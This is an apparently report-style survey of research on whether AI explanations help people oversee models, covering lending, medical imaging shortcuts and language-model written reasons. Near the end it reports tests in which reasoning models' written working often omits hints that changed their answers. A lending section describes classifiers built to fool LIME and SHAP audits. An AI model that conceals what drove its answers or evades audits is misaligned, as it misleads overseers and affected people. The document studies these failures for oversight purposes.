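Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had seemed to help only when the model was more accurate than the people using it. For a fairer test than most earlier experiments, they chose models about as accurate as their participants. About 1,600 online workers either judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The models were right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions.

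People who saw the model's answer and its confidence could do better than either people or the model alone. Adding an explanation brought no further improvement, but it made participants more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. Explanations written by human experts instead of generated from the model didn't improve results either, so poor explanations can't be the whole problem. Explaining the two most likely answers when the model was unsure, to make people consider the alternative, did no better than showing the model's confidence alone.

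Seeing the whole calculation can make errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, but they were no better at following those estimates when doing so would have helped them.

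A few apartments were odd, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them badly. Participants who could see the model's formula corrected these large mistakes less than those who could not. The researchers attribute this to information overload. People working through the formula may have had less attention left to notice that the apartment itself was odd. The formula was a completely faithful account of the model, so this result is evidence that transparency alone is not enough for oversight.

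### When agreement raises accuracy

In an invented example, a loan officer and a model separately assess the same 200 applications, and we know which applicants would repay. The officer is right on 160 and the model on 170. They disagree on 50, of which the model gets 30 right and the officer 20. Both are wrong on another 10, so the model makes 30 errors in total.

When the officer sees only the prediction, she defers to the model in 40 per cent of their disagreements, whether or not it is right. Adding a persuasive explanation raises this to 70 per cent, again whether or not the model is right. In the hypothetical case in the second-to-last row, she can check the explanation, and she defers in 70 per cent of the disagreements where the model is right but only 20 per cent of those where it is wrong.

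| What the officer does | Decisions right (of 200) | Model's errors corrected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 160 | 20 |
| Sees the prediction | 164 | 12 |
| Sees a persuasive explanation too | 167 | 6 |
| Sees an explanation she can check | 177 | 16 |
| Always follows the model | 170 | 0 |

The persuasive explanation raises the officer's correct decisions from 164 to 167, but she corrects half as many of the model's errors. A bank that measured only accuracy would call this an improvement, although it would get higher accuracy still by using the model alone. Only the explanation she can check leads to more correct decisions than the officer or the model makes alone.

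The general rule is short. Let R be the number of disagreements in which the model is right and W the number in which the officer is right. If an explanation raises the share of right answers she accepts by g, and the share of wrong ones by h, the number of correct decisions changes by

R × g − W × h

When g and h are equal, as with the persuasive explanation, accuracy rises whenever the model is more accurate than the officer (R > W). Here g and h are both 0.3, so the change is 30 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.3 = 3. Accuracy would rise even if the explanation made wrong answers more convincing than right ones, as long as h stayed below 1.5 times g.

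If the officer is more accurate than the model, W is greater than R and the same behaviour lowers her accuracy, as it did for the doctor with the weaker X-ray model.

Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its oversight was effective. The table shows why a count of interventions would be hard to interpret. An officer who often overrules the model may be correcting its errors or replacing its right answers with wrong ones. A bank could learn more by slipping files with known errors into the queue and counting how many of those errors its officers catch.

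### Results across many experiments

The largest synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

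An earlier synthesis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people who saw predictions with explanations did better than people with no help, but no better than people who saw only the predictions.

These averages don't contradict the maze experiments. Few of the tested explanations let people verify an answer, so the average over all of them would be close to zero even if the checkable ones worked well. The experiments in the 2024 synthesis were also published between 2020 and mid-2023, and models have become much stronger since. A reviewer working from the same data will outperform a stronger model in fewer cases, so her contribution depends more on information the model doesn't have.

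### Making people decide first

If people skip the check because it takes effort, one remedy is to force them to do it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 participants, who chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement for one ingredient in a pictured meal. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

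Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs mainly helped people whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy thinking hard. A bank might therefore find that its staff disliked such a design and that the people who most needed help benefited least from it.

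A newer experiment with doctors was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that became less reliable as the experiment went on. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and half gave their own first. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 60, then 50 and finally zero, while the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. In the last block, physicians who gave their own answer first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

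Only 12.5 per cent of the physicians reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5 per cent did so when the researchers asked directly. Physicians in the group that decided first became less confident in their initial answers during the experiment, although those answers got no worse. They may have been blaming themselves for disagreements that the failing AI had caused.

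The gap between 52 and 65 per cent is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, because each group had only 24 physicians. It does suggest that deciding first is not enough on its own. A first answer helps only if the reviewer has a reason to keep it when the machine's answer differs, and a physician who is unsure what she heard may not have one.

### Loan decisions

Green and Chen ran the best-known experiments on lending, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They asked online workers to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, using records from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. The workers saw a model's estimate in one of several formats, including one with an explanation and one that required them to make their own estimate first. Some formats improved the workers' estimates. But in every format, the workers could not judge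 the model's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

Their second study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), found that seeing a risk score made people more averse to risk when they decided on government loans for home improvements. Better predictions don't solve this problem. The 2,140 participants were members of the public, who made either bail decisions or loan decisions. Those deciding on loans had to balance the risk of default against the good the money would do, and their greater aversion to risk reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. A lender might keep a person in the process so that someone considers things other than risk, and the score seems to draw that person's attention away from them. An explanation that lists what raised the applicant's risk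 could well do the same, though the study did not test that.

In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022), non-experts invested in simulated peer-to-peer loans with an AI assistant. Some could also check the assistant against knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as relevant. These participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, but their investments did no better overall.

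All these participants were lay people who had no customers to answer to and knew only what the screen showed about the borrowers. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a randomised trial with professionals, the credit committees of a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. The committees already used information that the score did not contain, such as what loan officers had learned about a business. Giving them the score made them more productive and the lending more profitable. They also worked harder and got more done when they only expected to see the score later. The trial did not test explanations, but it gives some support to making people decide first, at least when they have information of their own and know that a score will soon reveal careless work.

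## Can explanations reveal faults in a model and help repair it?

Someone who looks at many explanations and knows how a sound model would behave can use them to spot a fault. They need a separate test to prove that the fault is real and that a repair has worked.

### The model that favoured asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

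*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

The project team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have corrected them for asthma, for instance by retraining without that feature, but didn't know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the networks might rate them as low-risk too. The team instead chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but let people check each weight and change it by hand.

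Caruana and colleagues later took one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible model that people can still read. It adds up a baseline, a curve for each feature and a heatmap for each of a few pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The model has one graph for each of its 46 features and 10 pairs of features, so a doctor can look through all 56. It was also slightly more accurate than the other models in the study. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, was 0.858. The AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

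The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because doctors treat these patients earlier and more aggressively. Nobody had noticed the latter two patterns in the 1990s. The old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Nobody thought to check because the rule-based system had produced no rule about chest pain.

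Doctors can delete a faulty graph or redraw it. Suppose that, before counting a patient's asthma, the model puts her log odds of death at −2.2, a risk of 10 per cent. The asthma graph subtracts 0.3, which lowers the risk to 7.6 per cent. Deleting the graph restores 10 per cent, and redrawing it at +0.3 gives 13 per cent. Doctors have to choose between these from their own knowledge, because the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Editing the finished model seems safer than retraining it without asthma, because retraining could shift part of the effect onto a related feature such as wheezing.

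Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed this fault because the test records contain the same pattern. A repaired model would probably score slightly worse on them, and records from another hospital would probably contain the pattern too. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. A health insurer only wants to know who is likely to die under the usual care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model good for insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

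The graphs describe the whole model, but an explanation for one asthma patient would contain the same −0.3. Doctors might have got the same hint from a SHAP value for the neural network, because asthma is a named feature and they know whether it should raise or lower the prediction. They don't know this for a single pixel of an X-ray.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that have little to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

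Much of the higher figure came from the difference in pneumonia rates, which were 34 per cent at Mount Sinai and about 1 per cent at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Among patients from the same hospital, who can't be ranked this way, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A second network could recognise X-rays from these two hospitals more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Its heatmaps were brightest in the corners, especially over a metal token that technicians use to mark left or right. They showed how a network can recognise a hospital, but not necessarily how the pneumonia network worked. The token wasn't essential, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. The researchers found by looking at the X-rays themselves that those from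 Mount Sinai's emergency department were stored with inverted colours.

Their best evidence came from varying how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data. They took 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network relied more on a patient's hospital when it revealed more about the diagnosis.

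*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined a more extreme case. Many early COVID-19 models learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The AUC of one such model fell from 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources to 0.76 on X-rays from elsewhere, according to DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which includes this study.

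The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained image generators to make positive X-rays look negative and vice versa, and the generators often added or removed markers. To test whether the model relied on the markers, the researchers swapped those of a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect.

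Several earlier teams had built models from similar data, published between one and three saliency maps, and noticed no shortcuts. DeGrave suspects that at least one of those models had shortcuts, and recommends examining maps for a large sample of patients. Examining that many maps takes a lot of work and some medical knowledge.

### Generated images of skin lesions

In the COVID-19 study, the researchers already knew from Zech's results that markers were worth checking. A later audit began without a list of suspected features. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless look-alikes, two of them from smartphone apps. For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to make two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier rated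 as benign and one that it rated as malignant. Two dermatologists compared thousands of these images in random order and described the differences in their own words.

The most common difference was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Other differences, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint, are not established diagnostic signs. A saliency map would probably have missed the tint, as LIME would miss a sepia one. The researchers tested the tint's effect by shifting the colour of 20,260 real images. The classifier DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign ratings, while the app Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested.

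The researchers couldn't test most of the other findings this way because no tool could reliably change only the pigment pattern, for example. The malignant versions also tended to have darker surrounding skin, but the researchers couldn't tell from the generated images whether the classifiers were reacting to skin tone or to lighting. Comparing a classifier's errors on patients with light and dark skin would answer the more important question of whether it works equally well for both groups.

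### Faults that nobody suspects

Successful audits don't show how often explanations miss a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues could measure this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) because they had planted the faults. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they gave every image in one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding this signal to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and sound if every signal moved fewer than 10 per cent.

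They then compared each saliency map with the ideal map for a faulty network, which would mark only the planted signal. On their scale, a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means a moderate resemblance and anything above 0.75 a close one. These are the scores for hand X-rays that contained the tag:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
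| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when the network had used it, but they also marked it fairly clearly when the network had not. An investigator therefore can't tell from the map alone whether the network used the tag. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both columns, and its maps were among those that barely changed when researchers randomised the network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even on blurred images.

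Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps of images without the tag gave no useful warning. This is a harsh test, because an investigator looking through real training data will probably find some tagged images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

In another experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a model before. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, which suggests that they doubted the classifier but hardly rejected it. One kind, a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, also lowered the median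 rating of a sound classifier from 4 to 3.

Only one group gave the faulty classifier a median rating below 3. This group, whose median was 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept such as stripes. But a TCAV user has to name the concept first, so the method is better for confirming a suspected shortcut than for discovering an unknown one.

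### From suspicion to repair

The successful studies suggest a procedure for developers:

1. Look at the explanations of many predictions, preferably with an expert in the subject.
2. Form a hypothesis, such as "the model uses the left-right marker".
3. Change only that feature, in the images or in the training data, and see how the predictions change.
4. Correct the data, edit the model or penalise it for using the feature.
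5. Train the model again if necessary, repeat the third step, and test the model on data from elsewhere.

Explanations help mainly with the first two steps. The third step proves that the fault exists, and the fifth proves that the repair worked.

Developers can sometimes form a hypothesis about a model's faults without explaining any of its predictions. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) built detectors for particular differences between images, such as sharpness and contrast, and checked whether these alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. It found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection made by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method takes less work than inspecting thousands of heatmaps, but it finds only the shortcuts for which someone has built a detector. *A Pipeline for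 Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a free tool that checks large collections before training and suggests which X-rays people should review.

Repairing a fault can be harder than finding it. DeGrave reports that the COVID-19 researchers tried to remove the markers by cropping each X-ray to its central 75 per cent. The retrained models did no better on outside data, probably because they relied on other differences between the sources instead. Better data did help. A model trained on Spanish X-rays, with positives and negatives from different collections, had an AUC of 0.70 on outside data. A second model, trained on positives and negatives from the same hospitals and the same period, had an AUC of 0.80 despite having only about a twentieth as many training images. Its saliency maps gave more weight to the lungs but still marked some of the shortcuts.

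If better data aren't available, developers can penalise the model during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). The developer sets Aᵢ to 1 for each input the model should ignore and to 0 for the others, and training then minimises

prediction error + λ Σ (Aᵢ × gradientᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ pushes the gradients of the forbidden inputs towards zero. This suits a marker in the corner of an X-ray. It doesn't suit a pink tint, because the tint covers the same pixels as the lesion.

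A clean saliency map is poor evidence that this repair worked, because the penalty acts on the same gradients that the map displays, and gradients can miss important pixels. The developer should swap the markers again and check whether the prediction still changes.

Testing on outside data can also miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. In both of the main COVID-19 datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had the disease, and a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, so it could use sex to improve its accuracy on both. Zech and colleagues mention a more dangerous case. Doctors use a chest tube to drain air from around the lung, so a network trained to detect that air may learn to detect the tube instead. It could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. To find this fault, someone has to suspect it, perhaps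 after seeing a heatmap highlight the tube, and then test the network on patients without one.

### Errors and discrimination in lending

Some faults are easier to spot when features have names, as lenders' features do. In the pneumonia data, the graph for heart rate had a strange shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

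A similar data error could lead a lender to refuse good customers. Suppose the training data left "months since last late payment" blank for people who had never paid late, but a new computer system enters 0. The model now treats these applicants as if they had missed a payment this month. One explanation is enough to suggest an error, because an applicant with a perfect record will see "recent late payment" as the main reason for her refusal. The lender can confirm the error by restoring the blank and scoring her again. It should then rescore everyone else with a 0 in that field, since most of them won't have complained.

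Discrimination is harder to find this way. Suppose a lender uses the same model in two cities. The model doesn't use race, but it adds 10 percentage points to the predicted default risk of anyone who lives in the south of either city.

| | Group A living in the south | Group B living in the south | Extra average risk for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 20% | 80% | 6 points |
| Second city | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

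Every applicant from the south gets a SHAP value of +10 for district when compared with an otherwise identical person from the north. This value is the same in both cities, although the feature puts group B at a disadvantage only in the first. To find the disadvantage, the lender has to compare the two groups' average scores, which requires knowing or estimating each applicant's group.

Attributions become useful once the lender has found a gap. If it uses the same reference for everyone, the gap between the groups' average scores equals the sum of the gaps in their average SHAP values. Suppose group B's average risk in the first city is 9 points higher, and district accounts for 6 of them. The lender then knows to examine district first. It can retrain the model without district and measure the gap and the accuracy again. The second measurement matters because the retrained model may use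 other features in place of district, as probably happened with other clues in the cropped X-rays.

Even a large gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. People in the south may really default more often, and Regulation B now also requires evidence of intent. If the model uses race or sex directly, the proof is simpler, because one can change only that feature and see whether the score changes. An attribution of zero for sex is weak reassurance, because a model that never receives an applicant's sex may still use features that reveal it.

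A dishonest lender could also hide direct discrimination from the explanation method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using German credit records among other data. Their classifiers discriminated against real people but detected most of the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create, and scored those using an innocent feature. The explanations then tended to name that feature. An auditor could still catch such a lender by changing only the applicant's sex in real applications and comparing the decisions, provided that the classifier does not mistake the altered records for artificial ones.

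## Can a language model's written reasons be trusted as explanations?

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write fluent reasons for almost any prediction. How much to trust those reasons depends on which model made the prediction and what information the language model received.

Take the loan applicant with a late payment and high debt, whose predicted risk of default is 55 per cent. A lender could use a language model in three ways:

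- It could give the language model her file and ask for both a risk estimate and the reasons for it.
- It could keep its own credit model, compute SHAP values, and have the language model turn "late payment +27.5, high debt +17.5" into sentences.
- It could keep its own credit model, give the language model only her file and the score of 55, and ask why the score is so high.

If the language model rewords SHAP values, the lender can compare the sentences with the numbers. If it is given only the file and the score, it has no information about the credit model and can only produce the reasons that lenders often give. If it makes the estimate itself, nobody can tell from reading its reasons whether they describe how it did so. Most of the medical research is about language models that make the diagnosis themselves.

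### Radiologists and GPT-4

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether such reasons help doctors. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different kind of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

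Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with working alone. The 7.2-point gain is several times the gain from heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment.

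But asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right this way, 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis and 13 when it gave a list with its best guess first, so the radiologists who saw the reasons also had better advice. The step-by-step format was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for this. The researchers also analysed separately the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The radiologists' accuracy on these was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasons, 95.8 with the list, 89.6 with the bare diagnosis and 77.6 without help, and the step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check leaves out cases where GPT-4's help made a larger difference.

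They think that the reasons helped radiologists to notice GPT-4's mistakes. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
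| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

The step-by-step reasons compare well with the list, but the list may have discouraged radiologists from considering diagnoses that weren't on it. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw the step-by-step reasons or only the diagnosis. They also accepted 94.0 per cent of the right diagnoses that came with wrong reasons, so they don't seem to have judged the diagnosis by its reasons.

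GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are more accurate, so doctors have fewer errors to catch. But this trial provides little evidence that written reasons would help them catch the remaining ones.

### Newer trials, and reasons with sources

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of presenting the reasons for a conversational system's diagnosis: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and text with highlighted passages. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, half of them with a version of the system that made more mistakes. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, ranging from 95.5 to 97.3 per cent. The more reliable version raised accuracy from 95.5 to 97.5 per cent.

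The format made more difference to speed and trust. The doctors took 106 seconds per case with the flowchart and 88 with the table, and their trust ranged from 3.0 out of 5 for the table to 4.2 for the highlighted text. They had only three answers to choose from and were nearly always right, so no format had much room to improve their accuracy. They also always had an explanation, so the study can't show whether having one helps.

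A more useful kind of written reason might cite a source that the doctor can open. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology, using CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

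Checking the sources was worthwhile, because CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most of the physicians thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But sources that seemed to support a wrong answer also misled physicians. When a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

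The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answers. Those already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not be what changed their minds. Everyone saw citations, so the study also can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the answer.

### People who cannot check the answer

Patients and loan applicants usually know too little to check a model's reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) put high school graduates in a similar position by giving them questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong. Each group had 25 participants. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

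| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full working | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the working | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Showing the working raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, so it apparently gave participants some useful information, although Palod and colleagues conclude that both the working and the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them. Giving arguments for and against was the only format that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but with groups this small the 6-point drop could be chance. Participants who saw both sides still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

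### Putting SHAP values into words

A lender that already has SHAP values needs a language model only to put them into words. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest part of this task. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted tree model on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, ranked the 24 features for each of 500 borrowers, and asked three language models to copy the rankings. They found one error in 3,000 outputs, where a language model had changed "past 2 years" to "past 2 months".

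That test measures copying, because the language models returned only a list of feature names. A written explanation must also give the direction of each feature's effect, meaning whether it counted for or against the person, and language models make errors with this. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models write narratives from SHAP values for several datasets. The cheaper models made more errors. In 86 per cent of the direction errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

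German credit records caused the most trouble, mainly because some values that sound bad, such as having no checking account, count in the applicant's favour there. The explanation card described earlier, which used similar records, included a warning not to open a checking account. A narrative that lists "no checking account" among the reasons for refusal would encourage the applicant to open one.

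The paper gives two causes for these errors. Sometimes the language model's general expectations about borrowers override the numbers it received. At other times, nothing in the numbers supports the bad outcome, so the language model justifies it by describing a favourable feature as a risk.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) goes through one narrative claim by claim. The credit model had given the borrower a 94 per cent risk of default, mostly because the loan was as large as a year's income. The narrative didn't mention the loan's size. It listed the borrower's age, income and plan to spend the money on a venture as reasons for the high risk, but according to the attributions the language model received, all three had lowered it. Nearly all the reasons in a refusal notice based on that narrative would have been wrong, though a single case can't show how common such errors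 are.

Software can catch such errors because the correct numbers are available. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative, then compares them with the SHAP table and reports every mismatch. The extracting model can also make mistakes. For a notice with four reasons, a lender could instead use prewritten sentences, which read less well but can't reverse the direction of a feature's effect.

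Measures of quality can miss these faults. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system whose narratives covered 94 per cent of the total SHAP attribution and scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human understanding, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP values alone. Coverage depends on which features a narrative includes, so a narrative could have high coverage and still get the directions of the features' effects wrong. Even an accurate narrative may not improve decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes such narratives as a cue to trust the model rather than an aid to deciding. A narrative that reports SHAP values perfectly still has the limits of SHAP, including its dependence on the reference.

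### Reasons for another model's score

Geng and colleagues also gave the language models each borrower's details and predicted risk, without the rankings, and asked for the four most important features. For the boosted tree model, the answers matched an average of 0.4 to 0.9 of the SHAP top four, depending on the language model. Picking four of the 24 features at random would match about 0.7 on average. When the language models were given two worked examples, they matched 0.8 to 1.5. The best result for the logistic regression was about two out of four, also with examples.

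Geng and colleagues conclude that lenders should use language models to put audited attributions into words, not to replace the attribution method. A better language model would have the same problem. The two invented credit card models from earlier give an applicant with five cards the same score but respond in opposite ways to a sixth card. A language model that receives only her file and the score gets the same information in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing the correct explanation.

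A system can easily end up showing a doctor one model's reasons beside another model's prediction. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical prototype that predicts diabetes with a random forest and explains the predictions with LIME. A language model with access to medical texts rewords the LIME output, which is a sensible use. But the language model also makes its own prediction with its own reasons, and the system shows those reasons whenever the two predictions agree, as they did for 82 per cent of patients.

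Two models can give the same answer but different reasons for it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) put 150 medical exam questions to six language models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but on average only 9 per cent of the clinical concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Differences in wording may explain much of this low overlap, because when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by at most 14 per cent.

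### Do the reasons mention what changed the answer?

When a language model makes the prediction itself, researchers have no ready-made attributions to compare its reasons with. They instead test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the reasons reflect the change.

In one such test, a researcher asks the model a multiple-choice medical question and records its answer, say B. She then repeats the question with a hint added, such as the sentence in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) about a Stanford professor who thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. If its written reasons give only medical arguments for C and don't mention the professor, they leave out what probably decided the answer.

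Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The test used 498 questions, mostly on academic and scientific subjects, and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the working acknowledged the hint between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. Young cites earlier tests that found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The percentages depend partly on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

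Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the working but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This matters because doctors and applicants would normally read the answer. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the working instead of the working itself.

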